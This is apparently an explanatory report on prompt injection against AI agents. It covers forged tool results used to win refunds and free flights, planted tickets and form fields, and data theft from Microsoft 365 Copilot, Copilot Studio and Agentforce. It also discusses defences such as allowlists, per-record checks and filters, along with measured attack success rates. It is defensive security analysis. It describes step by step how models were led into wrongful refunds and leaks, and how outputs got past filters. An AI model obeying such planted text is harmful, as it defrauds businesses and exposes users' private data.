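The security company WithSecure tried this on an assistant it had built for an imaginary bookshop. *Prompt injections could confuse AI-powered agents* (Pilkey, 2023) credits the work to the consultant Donato Capitella. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and had four tools for listing a customer's orders, issuing refunds, checking the current date, and retrieving the refund policy. The shop refunded an order only if it still hadn't shipped more than two weeks after purchase, so the adversary wanted an order to look older than it was. WithSecure had instructed the model never to trust the customer for the date and to double-check every refund against the policy.

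The assistant correctly refused to refund a week-old order for *The Great Gatsby*. It also tended to refuse when a customer simply stated a later date. Capitella then sent a message containing a fake call to the date tool, followed by a fake result with a date eight weeks in the future. The model skipped the real date tool because the conversation appeared to show that it had already used it. According to Pilkey, tricks like this got the assistant to process refunds for orders that did not qualify.

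A forged order list did more damage. It showed a delivered $7.99 book as unshipped and priced at $7,000.99, and the assistant refunded the higher amount.

Capitella also attacked the system without using false facts, by asking the model to repeat text that contained a refund call for $10,000.99. The surrounding code searched the model's output for tool calls and ran any it found, so it could not distinguish a call the model had decided to make from one the model was repeating.

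The large refunds were possible only because the refund tool accepted any amount. Stripe doesn't allow a card refund to exceed the original charge, so it would have blocked both of them, but it would still have allowed a $6.99 refund on *The Great Gatsby*. The system also used a dated design in which tool calls and their results reached the model as ordinary text, in a format that a customer could type. Newer interfaces put tool results in separately marked messages, which should make the results harder, though not impossible, to imitate.

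Amit (2026), of the security company Akamai, applies the same idea to a more elaborate system in *From Recon to Free Flights*. The target is Varda, a fictional travel agent with one main agent, two subordinate agents, and tools for searching and booking flights, taking and refunding payments, and sending email. The adversary wants a free flight.

Most of the work is preparation. The adversary first asks Varda about its procedures and tries requests it is likely to refuse. The answers reveal that Varda must not confirm a booking without a successful payment on record. The adversary then learns the names of the tools and discovers that the booking tool requires a transaction number. To find out what a payment result looks like, they make a legitimate booking and ask Varda to show the tool's output. They also learn that each flight offer has an identifier that soon expires, so they have to do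 the final steps in one session.

In that session, the adversary searches for a flight and notes its identifier and price, $602.24. They then insert a forged payment result for that amount, followed by a forged reply in which Varda acknowledges the payment and agrees to book. When they ask for the ticket, the model finds the forged payment in the conversation and calls the booking tool. The flight server receives a transaction number in the right format, does not check it against the payment records, and confirms the booking.

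Varda's instructions also forbid a refund without a confirmed cancellation. A forged cancellation would presumably satisfy that rule in the same way, and the traveller would have both the ticket and the money.

Amit says that a model cannot tell its own earlier output from text supplied by an attacker. That claim is stronger than the article can support, because Varda is fictional and the article gives no success rate. Akamai also sells a firewall for AI applications, which the article recommends. But the account of the booking server doesn't depend on how easily the model is fooled. If a server accepts any well-formed transaction number, an attacker needs only one bad tool call to get a free flight.

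The preparation costs the adversary little. In Amit's scenario it takes one genuine purchase, and the buyer of order 1042 has already made one.

### Variant B: a ticket that an employee's assistant reads

In variant B, the adversary never talks to the assistant:

1. The adversary sends a ticket that looks like a complaint about order 1042. It contains text meant for the model, which gives a false date for the order and asks for the refund to go to a new destination.
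2. An employee asks the assistant to go through the morning's tickets and deal with the simple ones.
3. The code fetches the tickets and sends them to the model together with the employee's request.
4. The model treats the text in the ticket as part of the work and proposes a refund of £80 on order 1042, with the adversary's destination.
5. The code attaches the key and sends the request.

The adversary doesn't need an account at the shop or an order of their own. If the shop numbers its orders in sequence, a valid number is easy to guess. The employee has made a reasonable request and is allowed to issue refunds, so checking the employee's permissions would not reveal anything wrong.

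Surapani and colleagues describe a similar attack on an application with several agents. A user asks for a summary of the invoices in an inbox, which requires only reading. One message contains text requesting a payment. The first agent passes the request to a finance agent but leaves out the restriction to reading. The finance agent's tool then receives a valid credential and makes the payment. The service at the end of the chain can authenticate its caller but cannot determine that text in an email led the agents to exceed what the user had authorised.

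### Where the refunded money can go

Variant B usually fails at the last step if the buyer of order 1042 paid by card, because the £80 returns to that card whatever destination the model proposes. The shop still loses the £80 and, according to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, the processing fee on the original sale. The adversary gains only if they wanted to hurt the shop or bought the lamp themselves. If they bought the lamp, the ticket is another way to carry out variant A, through an assistant that may have wider permissions than the one on the website.

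Other payment methods are less strict. If a customer paid by bank transfer and Stripe can't determine which account the money came from, it emails the customer to ask for bank details. According to Stripe's *Refund bank transfer payments*, the shop can specify a different email address when it creates the refund. An adversary who controls this address could receive the email and enter their own bank details. The theft might still fail, because the receiving bank may reject the transfer if the name doesn't match the account, and Stripe sometimes makes further checks before it pays. Variant B can therefore pay the adversary only if order 1042 was paid by bank transfer from an account Stripe can't determine, and the *destination* in the shop's refund tool is the email address.

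Some payment companies also offer *unreferenced refunds*, which are not linked to an earlier payment. Checkout.com's *Refund a payment without a reference* describes a version in which the shop names the card that receives the money. The shop must request the feature, the original payment must have been made in the United States with a card issued there, and Checkout.com runs extra checks to confirm that the recipient is the account holder. These conditions would exclude a lamp bought in Britain with a British card. Adyen's *Refund a payment*, a guide to refunds at shop counters, describes a less restricted version that can return any amount to any card presented at the terminal, but an outsider who can only send a ticket cannot present a card. The guide warns of the risk of refunding the same payment twice or entering the wrong amount.

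The card networks allow exceptions too. Visa's *Requirements and Best Practices for Purchase Return Authorization Messages for Acquirers* (2020) permits a refund to a different Visa account if the original account is no longer available or valid, or if its issuer declined the refund. So a story about a lost card fits a real exception, if the shop's payment company lets the shop use it.

The shop's own takings may be a better target than a refund. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) considers an assistant that can also change the account into which the payment company pays those takings. Sending refunds back to the original payment method does not protect these payments. In a test with a simulated shop, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, a fixed model output containing a call to replace the payout account with an attacker's.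 LangChain's default code ran the tool and changed the account. Because the output was fixed in advance, the test shows what the framework does once a model has proposed the wrong call, not how easily a model can be manipulated into proposing one.

### Why every layer passes the request

The refund request passes through four layers, each of which could in principle reject it. The table shows what happens in both variants when the attack works.

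| Layer | What reaches it | Why it passes the request |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The shop's instructions, the conversation and any tickets, as one stream of text | In variant A, the text contains an order record dated within the last 30 days. In variant B, the adversary's text appears to be part of the employee's task. |
| Argument format check | A function name with an order, an amount and a destination | The function exists, and all three values have the right type. |
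| Application | A well-formed call from its own model, during a logged-in session | The refund tool is one of the tools that the model may use. |
| Payment service | The shop's key, a payment and an amount, and in variant B an email address | The key is valid, and the payment has at least £80 left to refund. |

No layer establishes whether this refund is owed to this person. The refund isn't owed in either variant. The intended recipient is the right person in variant A but the wrong person in variant B.

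The model comes closest to checking whether the customer is entitled to a refund, because its input includes the 30-day rule, but the adversary wrote part of that input. The payment service has reliable records of the payment but doesn't have the shop's returns policy. A refund request to Stripe can give one of three reasons: the payment was a duplicate, it was fraudulent, or the customer requested the refund. None of these shows whether the customer was entitled to it.

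The application is in the best position to answer, because it can get the real date, the buyer and the original payment from the order system. But in this example, the application queries the order system only when the model requests a lookup, and it gives the result only to the model. If the model doesn't request a lookup, the code sends the refund anyway.

Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain, another framework called LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for agents. All three let a developer limit which tools or actions a model can use, but by default none of them checks whether a particular call is allowed with the values it contains. The Stripe toolkit forwards amounts, customers and payment references that the model has supplied. Developers can add such a check themselves, and Mellafe Zuvic makes no claim about what Stripe's servers may do with the request.

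The same gap can cause losses without an adversary. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) studies customer-service agents that have to follow company policy. The model usually receives the policy before it has retrieved the records that determine which rules apply, and often nothing checks its proposed action against both. In one example, an agent correctly retrieves a flight reservation and later cancels it even though the airline's policy forbids it and the record is still in the conversation. A model might similarly overlook the genuine record of order 1042 and refund a customer who has lost track of the date.

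### A price of zero

The values in a tool call can also be wrong in a way that a simple rule would catch. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a travel agent that the security company built in Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for making AI agents without writing code. The agent could create, read and update reservations stored in a SharePoint file, and it had a price list for extras such as a spa day. Tenable filled the file with invented customers and card numbers. According to SecurityBrief UK, the agent's instructions required it to verify a customer's identity before sharing any information or changing a booking.

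The agent at first refused to list the actions it could perform, but it listed them all after Tenable rephrased the request to look like part of the agent's own instructions. Tenable then asked for reservations 23 to 25 and received the card details stored in each. The developers had chosen an action that reads one reservation at a time, expecting this to limit what a customer could see, but the agent called it once for each number.

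Tenable just as easily got the agent to change a booking's price from $1,000 to $0. The agent needed permission to update reservations so that customers could change their dates or the number of guests, but the same permission also let it change the price.

Tenable designed the agent and the data for the test, so the result does not show that any business lost money this way. The agent also had no tool for taking payments, and a later billing step might have caught the zero price. But an employee without security training could plausibly configure an agent this way. The mistake is also easier to fix than the one in variant A. A customer should never be able to set the price of a trip, so a rule protecting the price field would have stopped the change. No similar rule for the refund fields would stop variant A, where all the values are legitimate and the refund is wrong only because of the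 order's real date.

### Deceiving a clerk and deceiving a model

Tests of AI agents use many of the same lies that people tell human clerks to get refunds. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a study of whether agents follow company policy, a simulated customer claims that a supervisor has already approved the request and becomes insistent if the agent objects. In another test, the customer claims to have already gone through the required steps with the same agent.

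Attackers can also succeed by leaving out relevant facts. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour et al., 2025) introduces an automated adversary that reads a company's policy and plans what to say and what to avoid. To cancel a ticket that doesn't qualify, it might falsely claim to have insurance and not mention that the ticket was a basic economy fare, just as a person could at an airline counter.

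Some protections that work for clerks therefore also work for models. Oolio's *Protecting your business from fraudulent refund requests*, a help page for shops, recommends giving refund passcodes only to a few trusted staff and having staff find the original sale and compare the last four digits of the customer's card. Adyen notes that sending money back to the original payment method helps against people who return stolen goods or use fraudulent receipts. This works even if the clerk believes the story, and it likewise defeats variant B for card payments even if the story deceives the model.

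A clerk reads the order date on a separate screen that the customer can't change. The customer can show a forged receipt or talk the clerk out of checking, but a clerk who checks will see the real date. A model lacks this protection because it reads the customer's messages and the order record in the same stream of text, and variant A exploits this. *PolicyGuard* also tests a case in which the adversary's text appears inside the results of the agent's own lookups, as if the customer could write on the clerk's screen.

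Repetition changes the odds. A clerk who has just refused a customer will probably recognise them when they come back with a different story. Unless the application keeps notes between chats, the model starts each new one with no memory of the last. If each attempt had an independent probability *p* of success, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With a 5% chance per attempt, 45 attempts would give the adversary about a 90% chance of at least one refund.

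Real attempts are not independent, however. Nakash and colleagues made four attempts at each of 20 forbidden airline requests, with OpenAI's older GPT-4o as both the adversary and the agent. Single attempts succeeded 70% of the time, counting only cases in which the agent carried out the forbidden action in the simulated airline. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of four would have succeeded about 99% of the time. Instead, at least one succeeded for 17 of the 20 requests (85%), and the agent resisted the other three every time. The adversary didn't learn from its failures between attempts, whereas a determined person would.

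A trick that works on a shop's assistant is also easier to share than one that works on a clerk. Clerks differ in their habits and how suspicious they are, but the assistant uses the same model and instructions in every chat, so a message that works for one customer has a good chance of working for others. In variant A, each customer can recover only what they paid, but if the buyer of order 1042 posts the message online, every customer who has missed the 30-day limit can try it. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, argues that concessions that look like one-off exceptions can become a serious cost when people repeat them, because some customers end up paying for others and the company has to spend more on monitoring.

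The assistant's speed makes this worse. A clerk serves one person at a time, and a manager may notice an unusual number of refunds during the day. An assistant can handle many chats at once, and in variant B a single request from an employee can trigger a refund for every ticket that contains the adversary's text. But if the available balance in the shop's payment account runs out, Stripe holds further card refunds until there is enough to cover them.

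The shop can look for wrongful refunds afterwards by comparing each one with the order date in its records. In variant A it also has the full chat and knows who the customer is, which is often more than it would have after a conversation at a counter. Getting the money back is harder, because Stripe lets shops cancel only some card refunds, only for a short time, and only by hand in the Stripe Dashboard.

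## Theft of data through the application's read access

A shop can't take back a customer list that an adversary has read, though it can sometimes cancel a wrongful refund. Permission to read is a form of authority, just as permission to pay is, and an application can use either for the wrong party. Owners can easily grant too much read access because a program that only reads seems harmless.

Sometimes the adversary asks the application for data, and the application fetches it with an account that has more access than the adversary does. In other attacks, an innocent user makes an ordinary request, and text that the adversary planted makes the model send the user's data out.

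### When the requester is the adversary

In the salary example from Siu and colleagues, an employee asks an agent to show what everyone earns. The agent might connect to the personnel database through a *service account*, which belongs to a program rather than a person. It has to answer many kinds of question from many employees, so its owner lets that account read everything. The theft then goes as follows:

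1. The employee types the question.
2. The model proposes a query for all names and salaries.
3. The code sends the query to the database under the service account.
4. The database finds that this account may read salaries and returns them, and the model arranges them in a table.

The database would have refused the employee, but, like the shop's payment service, it can identify only the application's account. The employee can therefore get the data by asking a plain question, without a forged record or hidden text.

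Quarkslab, a security company, built a medical assistant to demonstrate this mistake. Patients log in and ask about their own histories, and the model has a tool that takes a patient number and returns that patient's record. The testers logged in as John Doe, patient 1, and asked for another patient's history by number, and the assistant returned it. They then added an instruction that the model could access only the logged-in patient's records, and the same request failed. With that instruction still in place, they gave the assistant a web page about a diabetes study. A hidden comment in the page claimed that the study required patient 2's full history, and the model fetched and printed it.

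The added sentence changed the model's response to one request, but the tool could still fetch the same data. An access control applies the same rule however a request is worded. With an instruction such as "show users only their own records", the model's response also depends on everything else it reads, including text from the user the instruction is meant to restrict.

Quarkslab fixed the tool by adding a few lines of code that compare the requested patient number with the one in the login session and refuse the request if they differ. A shorter version removes the number from the tool call and always takes it from the session. Quarkslab then repeated the hidden-comment attack with the original instructions, which contained no restriction, and the tool refused. The demonstration used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and reported no success rates, so it is weak evidence of how readily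 a current model would follow such a comment. The repaired tool refuses mismatched requests whichever model makes the call. The travel agent that gave Tenable the card details in reservations 23 to 25 had no such check.

### Searching documents with one privileged account

Comparing two numbers works because each medical record belongs to one patient. Many workplace assistants search documents, which have more complicated permissions. A program first reads the company's files, cuts them into passages and stores the passages in an index. The simplest way to make sure it misses nothing is to run it under one privileged account. When an employee asks a question, the code retrieves the passages closest in meaning to it and gives them to the model.

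Suppose the file server lets only three directors open a memo about planned job cuts. If the index doesn't store that restriction with each passage, or the search doesn't apply it, an employee who asks whether their department is safe may get an answer drawn from the memo. This leak can happen without an adversary, since the employee may not know the memo exists, but an adversary would ask more questions to draw out more of it.

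The check from the medical assistant doesn't help here, because the tool call contains only a search phrase and no record number to compare. The code has to remove any results the requester isn't allowed to read before the model sees them.

In TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*, Simon Maxwell-Stewart of the security company BeyondTrust says that most organisations give these agents broader permissions than they realise. This access builds up through their tools, knowledge sources and identity, and nobody grants it in one obvious step.

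### When the requester is the victim

An application avoids these leaks if it reads only what its user is allowed to read. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails, meetings and files, works with the user's permissions, according to Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026). An adversary can still steal a director's emails by getting the director's own assistant to send them out.

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes the conditions for this kind of theft. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three capabilities:

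- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, which means any way for an attacker's text or images to reach the model
- the ability to communicate outward in a way that could carry the data to the attacker

An assistant that reads a mailbox has access to private data and is exposed to untrusted content as soon as it is switched on, since anyone can send it an email. Willison lists data thefts that researchers demonstrated against more than a dozen products from April 2023 onwards, including ChatGPT, Google Bard and Slack. The vendors fixed almost all of the vulnerabilities promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. This kept the data from reaching the attacker, though the models could still be misled.

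### From a planted instruction to the attacker's server

SearchLeak, the attack that Varonis found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how many steps such a theft can involve:

1. The attacker writes a link to Copilot's search page on Microsoft's own site. The address has a place for a search phrase, and the attacker puts instructions for the model there.
2. The victim clicks the link. Copilot runs the text as the victim's own request, without the victim typing anything.
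3. Copilot searches the victim's mailbox and finds the title of an email.
4. It begins an answer that contains an image, with the email's title written into the image's web address.
5. The victim's browser tries to load the image, which sends the address to Bing, Microsoft's search engine.
6. Bing's image search follows an instruction in that address to fetch a picture from the attacker's server. The request includes the email's title, and the attacker reads it in the server's log.

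Microsoft had protections against the last two steps. Copilot's page turned any web code in an answer into plain text, but only after the model had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already sent the request by then. The page also set a *Content Security Policy*, which here limited the sites from which the browser could load images. The policy blocked the attacker's server but allowed Bing.

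Some services put one-time login codes in the titles of their emails, and the title in Varonis' example contains one. An attacker who reads the code can use it to get into another account, so read access to a mailbox can yield credentials for services the assistant has never contacted. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and has fixed it.

SearchLeak also shows a limit of training models to ignore instructions in the material they read. The attacker's text arrived where the user's request goes, so a model that ignored all instructions in emails would still have followed it.

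### Links, images and searches as exits

Loading a web page or an image sends the requested address to whoever runs the server. If the model can compose that address, it can put private data in it.

Images suit an attacker best because the browser loads them without a click. A link works only if the user follows it, but its visible label can hide what the address contains. A web search sends the query to the search company, not to the attacker. Data can still reach the attacker if the search service fetches an address inside the query, as Bing did, or if the agent then opens a page whose address it composed itself.

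Researchers have found several ways to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The EchoLeak attack, disclosed in 2025, sent the data out in an image address. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes how the researchers used an alternative syntax for images to get past a filter, then looked for a way to send the data through permitted Microsoft domains, particularly SharePoint and Teams.

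In the newest case, Simonovich (2026) disclosed three attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot in *ReLeak*, published on 3 December for the security company Cato Networks. The attacker only had to send an email, which the victim did not need to open (AIAIAI.FYI, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026). When the victim later made an ordinary request, Copilot retrieved the email along with other material and followed the email's instructions. The data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code, and a documented block on outbound traffic from a sandbox did not stop the leak. Microsoft fixed the three routes between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks that used them.

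Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* points out that Copilot has access to private data and reads untrusted content by default. Outward communication is therefore the only part of the trifecta that Microsoft can realistically limit, which is why the fixes concentrate on stopping data from leaving.

### How often the visible answer looks harmless

A user who watches the assistant's answers may see nothing wrong. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Silent Egress* with an agent that fetches a web page and summarises it. The agent ran on a small, seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, and its context contained a secret such as an API key. The user always asked for a summary of the page, which contained text telling the model to send the secret to an outside server.

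Lan and colleagues placed this text in the page's title, description, body or a link. They delivered the page directly or through redirects, and had the model send the secret either whole or in four pieces. They tested each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs. They counted an attack as successful only when a request reached the attacker's server.

The attacker's server received requests in 423 runs, or 88%. In 95% of those runs, the secret left only through the network and the on-screen answer looked harmless, so a filter that inspected only the answers would have missed nearly all the thefts. In another 120 runs with ordinary pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server.

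Sending the secret in pieces made the attack less reliable. Requests arrived in 238 of the 240 runs that sent the secret whole and in 185 of the 240 that split it, and some of those 185 delivered only part of the secret. But a four-character fragment can look like routine technical data, which makes it harder for a filter to recognise.

The 88% comes from a setup that favoured the attacker. The model was small, it could see the secret directly, and its instructions contained no warning. However, the attack text was simple, and Lan and colleagues argue that models that follow instructions better might also follow injected ones better. They tested only this model, so the experiment doesn't show which effect is stronger.

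### Approved actions as exits

An attacker can also steal data through an application's ordinary tools rather than through a web address, as a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Studio allowed.

Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 22 January 2026, is the company's entry in the public CVE catalogue for the flaw, CVE-2026-21520. It states that an attacker without an account could view sensitive information over a network, and that the attack required no action by a user. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10, with a high loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity or availability.

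CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Studio agents, based on the findings of Capsule Security, the company that discovered it. An outsider fills in a form and puts instructions in an ordinary field, such as the one for comments. Copilot Studio joins this text to the agent's own instructions. The agent then reads customers' names, addresses and phone numbers from connected SharePoint lists and emails them to the attacker.

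During Capsule's tests, one of Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious, but the data was still exfiltrated. *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026), a VentureBeat article reposted on diyhaven858.wasmer.app, adds that the data-loss prevention filter did not trigger because the agent sent the email through a legitimate Outlook action. Capsule found the flaw on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026.

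In a similar case, Salesforce blocked one way of stealing data from Agentforce, its product for agents, but left another open. Willison's *ForcedLeak* (2025) describes an attack that began with a public form for sales enquiries. When an employee asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent put other customers' email addresses into an image URL. The image's domain had expired but was still on Salesforce's list of allowed sites. Salesforce then enforced a list of trusted URLs. According to the VentureBeat article, Capsule later got data out of Agentforce by email, which that list did not cover.

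TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* presents three laboratory attacks in which agents used only the tools their owners had given them. In one, an agent read support tickets from a database and replied in comments that customers could see. The database also held login tokens and API keys. A malicious ticket led the agent to copy these into a comment, and the attacker then opened the ticket and read them. The database tool was supposed to be read-only, so the attack also needed a known flaw that let a query bypass the restriction. The attack wouldn't need this flaw if the agent had an ordinary tool for posting replies.

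In another, a bank's customer uploads a passport, software turns the image into text, and an agent copies the fields into a database. The customer sees the result on a page and confirms it. TrendAI hid text in the passport image that described the record as incomplete. The agent filled one of the record's fields with details from other customers' passports, and the confirmation page displayed them to the attacker. TrendAI tried 200 versions of the hidden text on 13 models, for 2,600 runs. Most of the models' vendors had at least one model that leaked some or all of the data in response to at least one version. This shows the problem is widespread, but doesn't show how likely an attack is on any particular bank.

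Both attacks move data within the application, from a place the attacker can't read to one the attacker can, without sending anything to an outside server. The third element of the trifecta therefore has to include every place where the attacker can read what the agent writes, such as the chat in the salary example.

### What the trifecta leaves out

Understood this way, the trifecta is a reliable test for data theft. An assistant that reads only public product pages has no data worth stealing. One that never reads text from outsiders can't receive the attacker's instructions, though nearly all customer databases contain text from customers. If the assistant can't write anything the attacker can read, planted text may still mislead it, but the attacker can't obtain data through it.

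Removing one element does not protect against harms other than data theft. In the remaining TrendAI experiment, an agent reads support tickets and sets their priority, which requires permission to change records. A ticket led it to encrypt every customer's email address with a passphrase the attacker had chosen, then set the ticket's priority as usual. Customers could no longer log in by email or reset their passwords. No data left the database, so blocking every way to send data out would not have prevented the attack.

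The refund attack on order 1042 also works without the full trifecta. It needs only text from the buyer and a tool that can issue refunds. The buyer wants a refund and already knows everything in the order record, so the attack doesn't require private data or an outside server.

Willison offers the trifecta as a warning about stolen data. He also quotes a broader rule from a paper on designing agents, which says that once an agent has read untrusted input, its designers must make it impossible for that input to trigger any consequential action. This rule also covers payments and changes to records, but it would forbid a refund that follows from an honest complaint, as would the influence definition of Rajani and colleagues.

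### Blocking destinations, and what it costs

Applications usually block outbound destinations with an *allowlist*. Before a request leaves, code compares its destination with a list of permitted ones and refuses anything else. A request to an unlisted destination therefore fails even if an attacker has completely deceived the model.

Lan and colleagues compared a domain allowlist with warnings to the model, using 30 runs of an attack that had always worked. When the instructions told the model to treat web content as data, the attack still stole the secret in 20 runs. Marking the untrusted text with tags made no difference, and with both the tags and the warning, the attack still succeeded in 17 runs. With an allowlist of four domains, the model tried to send the secret every time, but no request got through.

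The secret also never got out when filters inspected the content of requests, but those results are harder to interpret. With a filter for random-looking strings, the model never tried to send the secret. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids such strings when monitoring is active. But the filter examines a request only after the model has written it, so it is unclear how the filter could have affected what the model wrote.

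The perfect score for the allowlist depended on the attacker using a server that was plainly outside it. The other attacks in this section got out in different ways:

| Attack | How the data leaves | Would an allowlist of web domains stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Web-page test by Lan and colleagues | A request to the attacker's server | Yes, if the server is not on the list |
| SearchLeak | An image address that Bing passes on | No, because Bing was on the list |
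| Copilot Studio form | An email from the agent | No, the agent needs a limit on recipients |
| Passport upload | The attacker's own confirmation page | No, the data stays inside the application |
| Encrypted email addresses | It doesn't leave | No, because the harm is to the records |

An owner therefore has to examine each permitted destination. Varonis advises treating any allowed site that fetches URLs on request as a possible route for data to leave. Lan and colleagues note that attackers can also take over legitimate sites or use pages on trusted sites that redirect visitors elsewhere. The list of permitted destinations also needs maintenance, as Salesforce's expired domain showed.

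A short list is safer but makes the assistant less useful. A research assistant has to open pages that nobody has approved in advance, and a sales agent that can email only colleagues can't write to customers. Turning off images removes charts and product photographs from answers. An application can preserve some usefulness by doing its web research first and cutting off outside access once it has read private data, but this doesn't work for tasks that alternate between web research and private data.

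Asking the user to approve each outgoing message preserves more of these uses. Salesforce pointed to optional human approval when Capsule reported the email theft. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, replied that an agent that needs approval for every operation isn't really an agent. Paz has a commercial interest in that argument, because Capsule sells software that checks agents' actions automatically. But Lan and colleagues also doubt that approval would work, arguing that users typically can't tell whether a request that claims to verify a connection is genuine.

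Some owners could instead filter out the attacker's text before the model reads it. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* reports that Microsoft's fix for an earlier Copilot Studio attack appeared to consist mainly of a classifier that blocked the known malicious text. Such a filter barely reduces the application's usefulness, but an attacker can try new wording. Willison is deeply suspicious of products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, because that is a failing grade in web security.

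The online shop can restrict destinations more easily than most applications. Its support assistant needs to contact the order system and the payment service, but it does not need to open other websites or email addresses that a customer supplies. It still has to answer the customer, so data can always leave through the chat. If the assistant can read every customer's orders, restricting destinations will not stop it from showing them to the person asking.

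## How often models carry out an adversary's request

An application needs limits on what it may read, pay or contact because its model may follow an adversary's instructions. If the shop's model always recognized the forged order record and ignored the planted ticket, the shop would lose nothing to either attack, no matter how much its payment key allowed it to pay. Developers try to make models resist such attacks more often by improving their instructions and training and by filtering what they read.

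### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

The markers between the shop's instructions and the customer's message can't keep the two apart, because the model processes them like any other text. Rescorla describes the input passing through successive layers of numerical weights to produce an output. The markers and the customer's words both influence that output. The shop's 30-day rule is also a sentence in the input, so the customer's words can affect how the model applies it. In ordinary code, the rule would be a comparison between two numbers, and nothing a customer typed could change how the computer made it.

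Programmers write ordinary software as rules, but developers train a model by adjusting its weights until it does well on examples. According to Rescorla, this means nobody can reliably predict how the model will respond to a new input, even one very similar to those examples. A shop that has tested its assistant against one forged record therefore knows little about how the assistant will handle a different one.

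Even with perfect markers, the model would have to judge which requests belong to its task. An employee who asks the assistant to deal with the morning's tickets wants it to act on customers' requests. "Please refund my lamp" is both material to process and a request, which the assistant should grant if the lamp qualifies. An adversary can word a request so that it seems to belong to the task.

### What warnings, training and filters each do

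A warning in the prompt is easy to add and stops some attacks, but it is just more input text, and nothing forces the model to follow it. Most attacks in the web-page test by Lan and colleagues succeeded despite a warning, and WithSecure's instructions to its bookshop assistant did not stop the forged date result.

Developers train models to prioritize the developer's instructions over the user's, and not to follow instructions in text that arrives through a tool. Google DeepMind (2025) had an automated attacker write indirect injections aimed at sensitive information, then trained Gemini on these scenarios to ignore the planted instruction and carry on with the user's request. This lowered the attack success rate without much effect on ordinary tasks. In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI describes training a model to attack its other models, so that the company could find and fix weaknesses before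 a wide release.

Ranking should help most with variant B of the refund attack, where a ticket contains orders that its author has no right to give. It should help less with variant A, where the forged record contains a false date but no order. There, the model has to recognize that a result from the order system can't arrive inside a customer's message. Developers can train for that too, but it requires separate training on which sources to trust for facts.

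A filter is a separate program, often another model, that looks for signs of an attack. Anthropic uses two kinds in Claude Code, its programming agent. Probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and a classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Either kind might catch variant B. In variant A, a filter on incoming text could flag the forged record, because few customers type something laid out like a database result. But a filter on tool calls would have only an ordinary refund to check, with the right order, amount and card. Filters can also stop legitimate messages. If a shop gets 2,000 messages a day, a filter that wrongly stops 1% of them will hold up 20 honest customers.

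### One set of attacks on 27 models

The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of trials in which the attack achieves its stated goal. That goal may be for the model to complete an action or only to attempt it.

Mellafe Zuvic compared how often 27 models attempted a forbidden action. The average rate was 60.3% for the 12 cheaper models and 18.9% for the 15 flagships, the developers' top models. Rates varied widely within each group, and some flagships had high rates. GPT-4o mini, one of the cheaper models, attempted the action every time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a flagship, never did. The tests ran in a sandbox, so no real secret or payment could leave.

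This matters for a shop because customer service involves many short conversations, which gives the shop a reason to pick a cheap model. Mellafe Zuvic infers that companies use cheap models for this work, without evidence about which models any particular company uses.

Wording made a large difference. For several models, Mellafe Zuvic compared a crude injection with one that asked for the same action but presented it as necessary for the user's task:

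| Model | Attempts after the crude wording | Attempts after the task wording | Paired trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 100% | 46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 57% | 70 |
| Mistral Large | 3% | 46% | 74 |

In a simulated payment agent, two inexpensive models received a request to redirect a payout, disguised as a routine update from the finance department. Each model attempted the redirection in 10 out of 10 trials. A tester who tried only a crude wording of the request would have concluded that Gemma was safe.

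The task wording did not always help the attacker. With Latam-GPT, it raised the rate from 32% to 52% in English but lowered it from 24% to 4% in Spanish, and the reasons are unclear. The wording comparison also used only one author's collection of attacks, each delivered in a single turn.

The position of the planted text also matters. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) ran 20 office scenarios in which one tool result contained an injection. Rashidi counted an attack as successful if the attacker's chosen address, file or other target appeared in an action the agent called. GPT-4o mini followed the injection in 12 of 20 trials when it was in the first tool result, 4 when it was in the second and 2 when it was in the third. Most of this drop occurred because the agent finished before reaching the planted text. It reached the second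 position in seven trials and followed the injection in four of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not follow the injection in any position, though in some trials it used no tools and so never read the text. In variant B, the assistant reads the tickets first, which gives the attacker the best position.

### The developers' own figures

Developers publish their test results for a new model in a *system card*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, includes a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark's 37 scenarios cover coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. Participants in public competitions wrote the attacks, and Gray Swan kept 1,804 that had worked well across several models.

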